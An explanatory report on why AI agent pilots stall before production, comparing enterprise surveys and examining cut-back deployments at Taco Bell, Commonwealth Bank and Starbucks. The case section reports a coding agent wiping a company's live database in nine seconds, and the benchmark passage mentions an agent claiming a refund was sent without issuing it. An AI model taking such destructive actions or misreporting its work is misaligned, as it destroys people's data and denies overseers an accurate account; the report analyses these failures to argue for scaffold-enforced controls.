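# Why AI agent pilots fail to scale, and what this shows about reliability

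## What is an agent pilot, and what counts as scaling it?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and takes several steps towards a goal, together with the software that runs it. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, prepare insurance paperwork and investigate computer faults. A company usually tests an agent in a pilot first, which is a limited trial on real or realistic work, with few users and close attention from staff. If the pilot goes well, the agent may move into production, meaning routine use on real work, where its outputs have consequences. Many pilots never reach production. Some people blame the agents, which can handle a task correctly one day and fail at it the next, while others blame the companies, citing budgets, old software and managers who lose interest.

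Suppose an online retailer receives about 2,000 refund requests a day and wants an agent to handle them. One request comes from a customer whose new kettle leaks. To handle it, the agent must complete ten steps: read the request, confirm who the customer is, find the order, check when it arrived, look up the refund policy, decide whether the kettle qualifies, work out the amount, issue the refund, update the order record and write back to the customer. A trained clerk would find none of these steps hard, but the eighth moves money, and it is correct only if the first seven were done correctly.

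### The model and its scaffold

The language model can't do any of this alone. It takes in text and produces text, and it keeps no memory between calls. It can request a tool, but other software has to run it. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes the same division, and distinguishes the scaffold (the instructions, tool descriptions and memory the model works from) from the harness (the program that calls the model and runs its tools). Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, treats the two words as synonyms. This report uses "scaffold" for both, meaning the software around the model that supplies context, calls tools, stores state and schedules checks.

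In the leaking kettle case, the scaffold sends the model the customer's message, the retailer's instructions and a list of available tools. The model outputs a short structured request, such as one to search the orders for a certain email address. The scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes a reply that calls no more tools, an error stops the run, or the scaffold reaches its turn limit.

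It matters whether a rule is enforced by the model or by the scaffold. Suppose the retailer wants a person to approve any refund above $50. It can write that into the model's instructions, and the model will usually comply. Or it can build the refund tool to reject larger amounts, and the tool will then reject a $60 refund whatever the model writes. Errors can also come from either part. If the order search returns last week's data, the agent will refund a kettle the retailer has already refunded, and a better model may not help. As Anthropic points out, testing an agent means testing the model and the scaffold together.

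A chatbot could have correctly explained the refund policy to the kettle customer, but she would still not have had her refund. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* does not count a simple chatbot as an agent, because the chatbot's language model writes answers without controlling how work gets done. The refund agent decides which record to look up next, and it changes records in the retailer's systems.

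Fixed automation has the opposite limitation. The retailer could write a program that refunds every unopened item returned within 30 days. The program can move money and treats identical requests identically, but it needs the facts entered in fixed fields. It can't interpret an email explaining that the kettle was a wedding present, ordered from somebody else's account, and only began to leak in the second week. OpenAI gives refund approval as an example of work that suits an agent because it involves judgment and exceptions.

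Many real systems fall in between. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps, and calls a system a "workflow" if programmers have laid out the path in advance. By that standard, a refund system that always goes through the same ten steps in the same order is a workflow, even if a language model does the reading and deciding. Few companies are so strict, and neither are the surveys. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked builders about any system they would describe as an agent or assistant. Most of the teams they interviewed ran structured workflows. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) defined agents more strictly for respondents, as systems that can plan and carry out several steps on their own.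 The wider sense is more useful here because a company that pilots a ten-step workflow runs into most of the same problems as one that pilots an agent in the strict sense.

### From a demonstration to 2,000 refunds a day

The refund agent might grow up in four stages. The figures are as invented as the retailer.

| Stage | Volume | Variety of cases | Access to live systems | Attention from staff | What an error does |
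|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A dozen requests | Tidy ones that the builders chose | A copy of the order database, no payments | The builders watch every run | Embarrasses the builders |
| Pilot | 40 a day | Real requests about kitchen goods | Reads live orders, proposes refunds | Two experienced clerks approve or correct each proposal | Costs the clerks time; a few slip past them |
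| Limited launch | 200 a day | All household goods | Issues refunds up to $50 | Clerks approve larger refunds and look through a sample of the rest afterwards | Reaches some customers and the accounts |
| Full production | 2,000 a day, more after Christmas | Everything the shop sells, gift cards and attempted fraud included | Issues most refunds | Clerks see exceptions and complaints | Repeats across many orders until somebody notices |

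The demonstration shows that the agent can do the job at least once, on requests that contain an order number and one clear complaint. Real customers send messages like "the blue one broke", and the pilot is the first time the agent handles requests that nobody has tidied up. The agent also gets better supervision during the pilot than it ever will again. The two clerks know the policy by heart, know that management is watching, and can read 40 proposals in a morning.

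The main change from pilot to limited launch is that the agent can now act; the volume only rises from 40 to 200. OpenAI recommends rating each of an agent's tools as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can change records or only read them, whether its effects are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. Searching orders is low on that scale, while issuing a refund is much higher because it changes the accounts, costs money and is awkward to reverse. Companies seem aware of the difference. Teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed often started with their own employees as users, because mistakes do less harm there and someone can step in. Some kept their agents read-only. One such agent investigates software faults and writes bug reports, but leaves the repairs to engineers.

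Full production brings unusual cases as well as more volume. Suppose one request in a thousand involves an order that two people paid for with two cards. At 40 requests a day, that case comes up about once every 25 days, so it may never occur in a pilot of a few weeks. At 2,000 a day, it comes up about twice a day. Other cases, such as gift card purchases, can't occur at all in a pilot limited to the kitchen department. The clerks' attention also doesn't grow with the volume. Checking every proposal as carefully as in the pilot would take fifty times as many hours, and the retailer wanted the agent to save hours.

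Scaling means extending an agent from a pilot to the full volume of work or to many teams. For the retailer, this could mean going from 40 requests to 2,000, or giving the same agent to the warranty department and the French branch. An agent may succeed at one kind of scaling but not the other.

Surveys also draw the line in different places. McKinsey (2025) offered "scaling" and "fully scaled" as separate answers, while the 2026 edition by Tinkoff and colleagues reports everything from "scaling" upwards as one group. Both ask about phases of use across a company or one of its functions, such as customer service or IT. Pan and colleagues instead asked about one particular system, and their answers included "pilot or limited deployment" and "active production". When the refund agent handles 200 requests a day, an executive at the retailer could truthfully tell McKinsey that the company is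 scaling agents, while the engineer who built the agent could tell Pan and colleagues that it is in limited deployment.

### Success, reliability and the person who checks

Before the pilot, the builders will probably have run the agent on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with known correct outcomes. Anthropic sketches a possible task in which the agent must verify a customer's identity, process a refund of no more than $100 and send a confirmation within ten turns. The test then checks the records to see whether the refund exists and the ticket is closed, because an agent can write "your refund is on its way" without having issued one.

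The success rate is the share of tasks the agent completes correctly, and builders usually measure it by running each task once. Reliability is how dependably the agent behaves correctly over repeated use and changing conditions. The two can come apart. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, imagine a refund agent that gets the same request five times, under the same policy, and approves it three times and denies it twice. They also compare two agents that both succeed 60% of the time. One always succeeds on the same tasks and always fails on the others. The other has a 60% chance on every task. The retailer could live with the first, if it found out that the failures were all gift-card orders and sent those to a clerk. With the second it would have no idea which refunds to look at. (How to measure this is a subject of its own.)

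Pan and colleagues adopt an older definition from engineering, in which reliability is the probability of running without failure for a specified period in a specified environment. A pilot can show that the agent is reliable on kitchen goods in March with two good clerks beside it. Scaling changes that environment, so the retailer can't simply assume the result will still hold.

How much this matters depends on whether a person reviews the agent's work before it affects the customer. The pilot uses human checking, meaning that a clerk reviews each proposed refund before it takes effect. In the limited launch, refunds up to $50 go out without prior review, so that part of the work is unattended operation. It remains unattended even though clerks review a sample the next morning, because any wrong refund they find has already been paid. One agent can therefore run unattended for small refunds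 and under human checking for large ones.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents should be held to a higher standard of reliability the more independently they work, and that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. If customers in the pilot got the right refunds, that result reflects the work of both the agent and the clerks. To learn how the agent would do alone, the retailer has to count the errors the clerks corrected and estimate how many they missed.

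### Four outcomes that people call failure

"The pilot failed" can describe at least four quite different histories.

The agent may never go into production. The retailer's clerks might be content with the eight-week pilot, but the security team then refuses to give the agent access to live payments. Or the clerks might be unhappy with the agent because they had to correct one in five of its proposals.

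The agent may launch and then stay small, handling only kitchen goods for years. That could be a disappointment if the business case was based on all 2,000 requests, but it could also be sensible if kitchen goods are where the policy is simple and the agent pays for itself.

The retailer may also launch the agent and later withdraw it, perhaps because the agent issued wrong refunds, a supplier raised its prices, or a newer product does the job better. Pan and colleagues' questionnaire has a single answer, "retired or sunset", for systems that their owners have shut down, cancelled or replaced, whether they were prototypes or already in use. That answer would apply both to an agent that sent money to fraudsters and to a prototype replaced by its successor.

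In the fourth history, the agent runs at full volume and works fairly well, but the company sees no gain in profit. Perhaps the clerks moved to other work and the wage bill stayed the same, or perhaps the saving is real but too small to see in the whole company's accounts. Tinkoff and colleagues measure the phase of use, costs within each business function, and the effect on company profit separately, so the same agent can count as scaled, as reducing customer service costs, and as having no effect on profit. It would be odd to call this a failed pilot, because the pilot ended long ago.

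The first of the four histories may not be bad news, since a pilot is a test and a negative result can be useful. Suppose the retailer finds that most refund requests concern unopened items less than 30 days old, which a few lines of ordinary code can handle, and that the rest are so complicated that clerks would have to review each one anyway. The retailer writes the code and drops the agent, having spent eight weeks and some clerks' mornings to avoid a much more expensive mistake. Even the companies that sell the models give this advice. OpenAI tells builders that a deterministic solution may be enough, and Anthropic recommends the simplest solution that works.

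Stopping a pilot is also right when the agent misses a standard that the retailer set beforehand. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent leaves its pilot, much as an aircraft system needs certification before it enters service. If the retailer required the agent to decide identical requests the same way, and it doesn't, the pilot has served its purpose. The retailer learns much less from a pilot that ends because its sponsor took a job elsewhere, though both are counted in the statistics as pilots that did not scale.

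## How many agent pilots stall, and what reasons do companies give?

There is no public register of agent pilots, so the available figures come from surveys, nearly all of them run by firms with a commercial interest. Most of these firms asked one executive about a whole company at a single point in time. Calculating an actual failure rate would require a list of pilots and the outcome of each.

### How many companies have scaled an agent?

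McKinsey's 2026 survey treats agents separately from other AI. Tinkoff and colleagues collected answers from 1,719 people in 97 countries between May 4 and June 8, 2026, and weighted them by each country's share of the world economy. Among respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in one or more business functions, up from 27% in 2025. At smaller organisations the share was 22%, almost unchanged from 2025.

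In the same survey, no more than 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in any single function. IT had the highest share, followed by knowledge management and software engineering. This figure is lower than the 40% partly because it covers all respondents, while the 40% covers only large organisations. The rest of the gap arises because the 40% counts organisations that have scaled agents in "one or more" functions. For example, if one company in a group of ten has scaled an agent only in IT, another only in marketing, a third only in customer service and a fourth only in its warehouses, then four in ten have scaled an agent somewhere, but no function is above one in ten.

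Across the two size groups, about 29% of respondents report scaling agents somewhere in their company. The shares for the eleven functions add up to 84 percentage points, so a company that scales agents does so in roughly three functions on average. Large companies also have more departments where an agent might succeed, which probably explains part of why they report scaling more often than smaller ones.

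A third of the large organisations were still experimenting with agents or piloting them. Some of these pilots may have begun only a month before the survey, so they can't all be counted as failures. The share was down from 43% a year earlier, which suggests that at least some large companies have got past the pilot stage.

Only 37% of McKinsey's respondents said that AI of any kind had added to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025. McKinsey sells advice on reorganising companies around AI, so it benefits if readers conclude that the problem is their organisation, not the technology. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a reason to be cautious about McKinsey's explanations of them.

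Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) comes closer to a rate for pilots. In August and September 2025, the firm, which also advises companies on AI, asked 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries to estimate the percentage of their AI experiments that had moved into production. A quarter estimated 40% or more, and 54% expected to reach that level within three to six months. These are executives' guesses about AI in general, and an agent that approves refunds is much harder to launch than a tool that summarises meetings.

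Estimates of how many companies have agents in production vary widely. Deloitte's technology trends report for 2026 puts it at 11%, with 38% piloting. Mayfield's *The Agentic Enterprise in 2026* (2026) gives 42%, based on 266 technology leaders in the venture capital firm's network. Another investor's report, Wing VC's *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, finds 56% of large enterprises in "early or large scale production". Investors in technology companies will tend to hear from enthusiasts when they ask technology leaders they may already know.

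The median respondent in Wing's survey also expected 50% of their company's AI pilots to end without reaching production. None of these surveys includes ordinary IT projects for comparison, so they can't show whether agent pilots stall more often than those projects do.

### The 95% figure

In August 2025 Fortune, Forbes and many others reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. This is the most famous figure on failed pilots, and one of the weakest. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from Project NANDA, which grew out of MIT's Media Lab and develops infrastructure for AI agents. The report draws on interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, survey answers from 153 senior leaders at four conferences and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, all carried out between January and June 2025.

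Their main chart shows that 60% of organisations had investigated generative AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully implemented one. The 95% figure covers all the other organisations, including, as the podcast host Wiblin (2026) points out, the 80% that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, one in four succeeded.

The one-in-four figure is also uncertain. If the percentages come from the 52 interviews, about ten organisations ran a pilot and two or three succeeded. With three successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Challapally and colleagues do not give the sample size for the chart, and write only that sample sizes vary by category. Their interview script included the right questions: how many pilots the organisation had launched since January 2024, and how many it had deployed at scale.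 But they published neither total, and they concede that they lack precise data on the number of initiatives.

*The GenAI Divide* defines success in two ways. Beside the chart, a tool counts as successfully implemented if users or executives have remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, success means deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable indicators, and returns are measured six months after the pilot. An agent that runs every day and roughly pays for itself would meet the appendix's definition but could easily fail the first. Elsewhere, the paper describes the same result as 95% of organisations "getting zero return", which follows from neither definition.

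Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, made this last objection soon after the report appeared. He could find no support for the 95% beyond the chart, and noted that falling short of a marked and sustained effect is a long way from earning nothing. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, quotes his conclusion that NANDA should release the full data or retract the report. Raynovich adds that the chart doesn't make clear whether the 5% is a share of all organisations or only of those that ran pilots. The report's summary does support the first reading, which is Wiblin's. (Raynovich has an interest too. His firm, Futuriom, is building a database of successful AI projects, and he admits that this tilts his own evidence the other way.)

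Challapally and colleagues conclude that AI tools fail because they don't learn or remember, and that agents are the solution. They recommend NANDA's own technology by name. The most quoted statistic about failing agent pilots is therefore about generative AI tools in general, and it comes from people who were promoting agents. Two months later, a Wharton report had the opposite headline, that 75% of enterprises already saw positive returns from generative AI. *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) compares the two reports.

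### 78% have pilots and 14% have scaled

This pair of numbers also appears often. SoftCircles' *Why AI Agent Pilots Struggle to Reach Production*, for instance, credits it to Digital Applied, a marketing agency that sells automation services and appears to be the original source. According to Digital Applied's *AI Agent Scaling Gap March 2026* (2026), the figures come from a February and March 2026 survey of 650 technology leaders at organisations with 500 or more employees.

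The agency counts an agent as scaled only if it handles more than half of its intended volume across the organisation, with automated quality monitoring and a set procedure for incidents. The retailer's refund agent would not qualify at 200 requests a day, or even at 2,000 if clerks monitored its quality by hand.

The bigger problem is that outsiders can't check the survey. In its article, Digital Applied doesn't provide the questionnaire or the data, name the firm that did the fieldwork, or explain how the 650 leaders were recruited. Yet it reports some very exact results, such as that companies that settled who owned an agent only after an incident were 5.7 times as likely to withdraw it. In a second article, it reports that 31% of enterprises have an agent in production and that 88% of pilots never get there, crediting both figures to other firms. The survey may be genuine, but it deserves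 much less weight than McKinsey's or Deloitte's until somebody publishes the questions and the sample.

Statistics can also change when they are repeated. *75% of AI Pilots Never Scale*, an advertisement by the IT services company Ensono, promotes research by the analyst firm Forrester. In Forrester's summary of that research, *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026), three-quarters of enterprise leaders say they are adopting agents. The summary says that only a small minority have agents in meaningful production, but it gives no failure rate for pilots.

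### A forecast that has a year left to run

In June 2025 the research and advisory company Gartner (2025) predicted that organisations would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of escalating costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Some coverage gave risk controls less attention. Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025), for example, mentioned only costs and unclear value in its opening.

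Gartner's announcement gives no calculation to support its 40% cancellation prediction. It cites a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but the results it reports cover how much their organisations had invested in agents (19% significantly, 42% conservatively), not cancellations. The prediction therefore rests on the judgment of Gartner's analysts. They talk to many companies, which gives their judgment some weight, but they also sell those companies reports on avoiding failure, which is a possible source of bias.

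Even a correct forecast would be hard to interpret. Gartner complains that vendors relabel chatbots and older automation as agents, and estimates that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents actually do. It also thinks that many projects described as agentic don't need an agent. If a company cancels a relabelled chatbot, the project may count towards the 40% even though its cancellation is weak evidence about agents.

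### Agents that companies launched and then withdrew

In January 2026, Sinch, which sells the infrastructure behind businesses' calls and messages, surveyed 2,527 managers and executives responsible for AI in customer communications. They worked in ten countries, at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. An independent panel supplied the respondents, and the survey excluded organisations with no plans to use AI for this purpose (Sinch, *About “The AI Production Paradox” research*, 2026). *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) reports that 62% of the organisations had an agent live, and that 74% of those that had deployed agents had at some point withdrawn one.

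The 74% in Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) is the share of companies that answered yes when asked whether a deployed agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure". That would include a retailer that switched off its refund agent for one afternoon, fixed it and has used it ever since, as well as a retailer that withdrew one bad agent but kept five good ones. The share of agents that companies have abandoned for good could be far lower. "Governance failure" is also a broad term, since the possible answers include both false statements to customers and leaked personal data.

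Among organisations that described their safeguards as fully mature, 81% reported withdrawing an agent. Sinch prefers the explanation that companies with good monitoring catch failures that others miss, though the figure could also mean that the safeguards don't work. Technical leaders were more likely than business leaders to report a withdrawal (77% against 69%), so the answer depends partly on how closely the respondent works with the system. This gives Sinch's explanation some indirect support, but knowing that a colleague switched off an agent is different from detecting its errors.

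Another possible explanation is that companies with mature safeguards have probably run more agents for longer, so they have had more chances to be able to answer yes to a question that asks about "ever". Choosing between these explanations would require the number of errors per thousand conversations and a record of how staff found each one. Greg Carlucci, a Gartner analyst, told Customer Experience Dive that the withdrawals might even be a good sign, because they show that companies are testing, learning and trying to get it right.

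Sinch's commercial interest is unusually visible on the cover of the North American edition of *The AI Production Paradox*, where the company tells readers that the problem is their "comms infrastructure", which is what it sells. Its main evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between satisfaction with that infrastructure and confidence in deploying AI. Sinch presents this satisfaction as the best predictor of success, but the correlation only shows that it predicts confidence. Sinch also found that 75% of the confident companies had withdrawn an agent, almost exactly the overall average.

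### The reasons companies give

Deloitte surveyed 501 senior managers and executives in the United States between April and June 2026. All of them already had at least a pilot, so their answers are a useful source of reasons. Insurance-Canada.ca's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* reports that only 15% had scaled a coordinated system of several agents, which is harder than scaling a single refund agent. Many of those used it for low-risk work with a low return. The table lists the respondents' complaints alongside those from the other sources.

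| Source | Whose view | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, as reported by Insurance-Canada.ca | 501 US leaders with at least a pilot | No unified, accessible data (72%); cannot trust and govern agents (70%); integration too costly and complex (67%) |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Respondents whose organisations use AI | Running costs limit use of AI (20%) and of agents in particular (about 10%) |
| Challapally and colleagues | Sponsors and users in 52 organisations | Unwillingness to adopt new tools came first, quality of output second |
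| Sinch | Companies with live customer agents | Withdrew an agent over leaked personal data (31%), false statements or harm to the brand (22%), or lack of an audit trail (16%) |
| Digital Applied | Technology leaders whose attempt to scale an agent had stalled or failed, in a survey nobody can inspect | Old systems and integration (63%); uneven output at volume (58%); no monitoring (54%); unclear ownership (49%); too little data from the company's own field (41%) |
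| Gartner | Its own analysts | Costs, unclear value, weak risk controls |

The percentages aren't comparable across rows, since some respondents could pick several reasons and others were describing one kind of event. Respondents chose data and integration wherever they could, and concerns about reliability, in some form, ranked close behind. Running costs look less important than Gartner's forecast suggests, since only about one in ten respondents told McKinsey that costs had constrained their organisation's use of agents.

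Deloitte explains most fully why a pilot can hide these problems. A small team can run one in a few months, on clean data, in an isolated environment. Production adds security reviews, compliance checks, connections to existing systems, monitoring and maintenance. A project that managers expected to take three months can take eighteen. A new pilot is cheap and carries little risk, so the company starts another one and puts off the harder work of moving the first into production. One healthcare executive told Deloitte that many people who launch pilots have no answer when asked how they would scale them up.

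### Is the bottleneck the company or the agent?

McKinsey and Forrester both blame the companies running the pilots. Tara Balakrishnan, one of McKinsey's authors, writes that the limiting factor is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change". She cites 92 respondents who attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and describe its value as significant. Nearly three-quarters of them have fundamentally redesigned workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the other respondents. In most business functions, they are also more than three times as likely as the others to be scaling agents.

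However, Tinkoff and colleagues selected this group by its results. Redesigning the refund department may make an agent succeed, but a retailer also has more reason to redesign the department if its agent already works well than if the agent keeps making mistakes. A survey taken at one moment can't show which came first.

Forrester argues that capable agents already exist and that most companies lack the systems to support them, such as a way to coordinate agents and control what each one may access. It points to OpenAI, which has run an internal software development workflow for months with little intervention, and to the coding company Cursor, which has deployed agents that work for long stretches. In comments that accompanied the research, Forrester analyst Brian Hopkins said the gap "isn't about models or ambition" (CMOtech Asia, 2026). These examples show that long-running agents are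 possible, but they come from companies that build AI for a living and mostly involve software, where a program can run tests on the agent's work. A refund agent that reads an ageing order database doesn't have tests like these to catch its mistakes.

McKinsey's numbers support a better argument for blaming organisations. Large and small companies can mostly buy the same models, yet over one year large companies made progress with agents and small ones didn't, so model quality alone can't explain the difference. But unreliable agents could still be part of the cause, because a large company can afford engineers to work around an unreliable agent and staff to catch its mistakes, and a small company often can't.

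In June 2025, Gartner analyst Anushree Verma said most agent products had little value because models weren't mature enough to pursue complex business goals on their own or follow nuanced instructions over time. Models have improved a great deal since, so her statement is weak evidence about agents today. More recently, Daniel Morris, the product chief at Sinch, said that what breaks after launch is "reliability in the real system", by which he meant data, workflows, integrations and unusual cases. Builders seem to agree, since reliability was the top challenge they reported to Pan and colleagues.

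Morris counts data and integrations as reliability problems, while McKinsey and Forrester would call them organisational. The argument is hard to settle because both descriptions can fit the same event. When the order search returns last week's records and the agent refunds the same kettle twice, the engineer calls the agent unreliable, while the head of IT blames an old database.

"Unclear value" is even more ambiguous. Suppose the retailer's clerks find so many errors in the pilot that they check every proposed refund line by line, which takes nearly as long as doing the refunds themselves. The finance director sees a bill for the agent and no hours saved, so when asked why the pilot stopped, she truthfully answers that its value was unclear. Her answer is recorded in the survey as a business reason, even though the cause was that nobody could trust the agent enough to stop checking it.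 Ensono quotes a passage from Forrester's full report that says, in effect, that pilots rarely deliver the economic impact executives want, even when they succeed technically. We would expect this from an unreliable agent if "succeed technically" means that customers got the right refunds while clerks checked everything.

Staff resistance can also hide problems with the tools themselves. Challapally and colleagues found that unwillingness to adopt new tools was the most common barrier, yet many of the same employees used ChatGPT and described their company's official tools as unreliable. One lawyer they interviewed worked at a firm that had paid $50,000 for a contract analysis tool, but she kept using ChatGPT for drafting because its output was better. The vendor said that both used the same underlying technology. If so, the problem was probably the software the vendor had built around the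 model, rather than the model itself or the lawyer's attitude.

Builders can also report a reliability problem when the cause is the company's unclear policy. If the retailer has two versions of its refund policy and its clerks disagree about which applies, the agent will look inconsistent however good it is, and a better model won't solve the problem.

Companies have to log every action an agent takes on its own and be able to defend it to an auditor. Forrester calls the cost of doing this the "trust tax", and it is currently too high. Some of the cost would remain even if agents never made mistakes, because a bank, for example, must keep records of human decisions too. The rest comes from the need to find the mistakes agents do make. Executives filling in a questionnaire have no reason to separate the two.

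Surveys would be more informative if they asked about one particular pilot, including how often staff corrected the agent, how many minutes each check took, and whether the company would have gone ahead if the agent had made no errors. A company that answers yes to the last question had a reliability problem, even if it gave a different reason for not going ahead.

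## What went wrong in deployments that were cut back or withdrawn?

Named cases can be more informative than surveys of executives, where an answer such as "unclear value" doesn't show what the agent did. A few companies have had to explain publicly why they cut back an AI system or reversed a decision based on one, and unions, customers and journalists have added details the companies left out.

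These cases can't show how often deployments fail, because the cases that become public are the embarrassing ones. A retailer can end a refund pilot without announcing it, and newspapers don't report on an agent that issues refunds correctly. Some companies cut jobs because of AI and later hire people to do the same work. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*, writes that these reversals are common enough to have a nickname, the "AI boomerang", but that their frequency is "hard to know".

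The cases also differ in what failed. Sometimes the agent takes a wrong action or ignores an instruction, for example by refunding a kettle that the customer dropped. In other cases the agent does its job, but the deployment may still fail because the retailer has dismissed the clerk who would handle difficult refunds, the database is bad, or customers are annoyed that they can't talk to a person.

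Two of the companies below, Starbucks and Ford, used AI to count stock and inspect vehicles, so their systems weren't agents in the sense of a language model with tools. But both later gave some of this routine work back to people, for reasons that could apply to agents too.

### Taco Bell's drive-throughs

Taco Bell uses voice AI to take orders from drivers, who may be speaking over engine noise or change their minds halfway through. By July 2024, it was running at more than 100 restaurants in 13 states. Company officials said it had brought more accurate orders, shorter waits and higher profits, Morris (2024) reports in *Taco Bell is bringing AI to hundreds of drive-thrus nationwide*. Taco Bell's owner, Yum Brands, planned to extend it to hundreds of restaurants by the end of the year. invidis' *Taco Bell Has Processed 2M+ Drive-Thru Orders Using AI* (2024) reports that Yum's finance chief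 announced in November that the system had processed more than 2 million successful orders at over 300 restaurants.

That figure counts only successful orders, so many drivers could still have had reason to complain. If the system got 99% of orders right, 2 million successes would come with about 20,000 failures. If it got 95% right, there would be about 105,000 failures.

In March 2025 Yum began working with the chipmaker Nvidia on a voice system, which it put into about 500 restaurants. Restaurant Dive reports that by August Yum had to slow the rollout and rethink it, because customers were complaining and pranksters had discovered that they could order things like 18,000 cups of water.

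The order for 18,000 cups of water was an odd failure of the agent, because the system apparently understood the request. Any employee would have known that nobody wanted that much water. The simplest fix is in the scaffold, where the ordering software can reject improbable quantities. The complaints are harder to classify, because an irritated driver may have received the wrong taco or may just dislike talking to a machine.

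McGraw Hill's *Taco Bell Is Having Second Thoughts About AI at the Drive-Thru* (2025), a summary for students, concluded that, for the moment, only people could handle drive-through ordering. Yet by July 2026 Taco Bell had voice AI from another supplier, Omilia, in more than 890 restaurants across 38 states. Yum, Taco Bell's owner, works with several suppliers, so Omilia's system may not be a repaired version of the one that drew the complaints.

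According to the company's own data, reported in Fox Business' *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*, voice AI takes orders about as fast as employees do, and sometimes faster. The company also says that restaurants with voice AI keep their staff longer. This is weaker evidence, because Yum had earlier described many franchisees as eager to try the technology, and they may run better restaurants anyway.

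McDonald's tested an automated ordering system from IBM at more than 100 US drive-throughs but ended the pilot in 2024 after customers complained about their orders, according to CBS News. It has since said that it will explore automated ordering again. Taco Bell's system, by contrast, launched, ran into trouble and then grew again.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, introduced a voice bot to triage incoming calls. The bank wanted to automate simple requests and free its staff for complicated ones. It said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, and at the end of July it announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service jobs, ITPro reports.

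Calls to the bank had in fact risen. Managers were paying for overtime and putting team leaders on the phones (The Nightly, *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*). The employees were well placed to notice this, and they and their union, the Finance Sector Union, pressed the bank for weeks. In August the bank gave in and let the affected employees keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave voluntarily (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*).

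The bank paid for the overtime and apologized publicly for the mistake. The 45 employees spent about three weeks expecting to lose their jobs. In a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, the bank blamed an assessment that "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", rather than the bot.

The bank's figures could have raised doubts earlier. A reduction of 2,000 calls a week, divided among 45 people, is about 44 calls each, or nine per working day. A full-time employee who took only nine calls a day would spend most of an hour on each. The bot had therefore replaced the work of far fewer than 45 people, unless the calls were that long or the bank expected the reduction to keep growing.

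It is also possible that the bot did take 2,000 calls a week off the staff while the total went up. Suppose the staff used to answer 50,000 calls a week, and customers then began making 54,000. If the bot handled 2,000 of those, the staff would still get 52,000. In that case the bot worked, but the staffing forecast was wrong. Alternatively, the bot may have caused some of the extra calls by sending callers to the wrong place, so that they rang again. The total number of calls is consistent with both explanations, so the bank would need to know how many callers rang back about the same problem.

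### Starbucks' stock counts

Starbucks used an AI tool from NomadGo, a startup of about 30 people, to count the stock in its stores. *Why the Starbucks AI inventory tool failed at full scale* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a full national rollout, so the company was evidently satisfied with what it had seen before then.

Starbucks abandoned its AI inventory tool after nine months and multiple errors, and went back to counting by hand (Hale, 2026, *Starbucks abandons AI inventory tool after only nine months following multiple errors*). It told NomadGo of the decision on April 3, 2026. Starbucks said it needed to focus on "consistency and execution at scale", which could refer to the tool's mistakes, differences in how stores used it, or both. Store employees were best placed to notice a wrong count because they could see the shelf.

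Inventory counting shows why a fairly accurate system can still be useless at scale. Suppose a store has 200 products and a tool counts 98% of them correctly. Each full count then has about four errors, and the tool doesn't show where they are. In a trial, a keen manager may recount a few shelves and be impressed by the tool's accuracy. In routine use, an employee who needs the right number of milk cartons has to recount them, and finding all the errors requires recounting everything. The tool would save time only if the store could tolerate the errors or the tool could flag the counts likely to be wrong.

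### A database deleted in nine seconds

*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds and then produced an apology. One bad run was enough to cause the loss, so the volume of work hardly matters. Forrester cites Cursor's agents as examples of capable ones. That can be true despite this failure, because many successful sessions don't rule out a rare and very damaging one.

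The agent itself failed here, by taking a wrong action on a live system. The error was obvious, but the company noticed it too late. Nine seconds is too short for someone watching the screen to read a command, understand what it will do and stop it. Human supervision helps with this kind of error only if the software holds the command until a person approves it.

The access controls failed as well, because the agent could not have deleted the database without permissions that allowed it. A company can protect its data by giving a coding agent a copy, or a login that can read and add records but not delete them. Telling the agent to be careful is weaker protection, as is a refund limit that exists only in the instructions.

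An agent's apology does not prevent it from repeating the mistake, because its next session starts without any trace of the incident unless somebody changes the instructions, the stored notes or the permissions.

### Ford and Klarna hire people again

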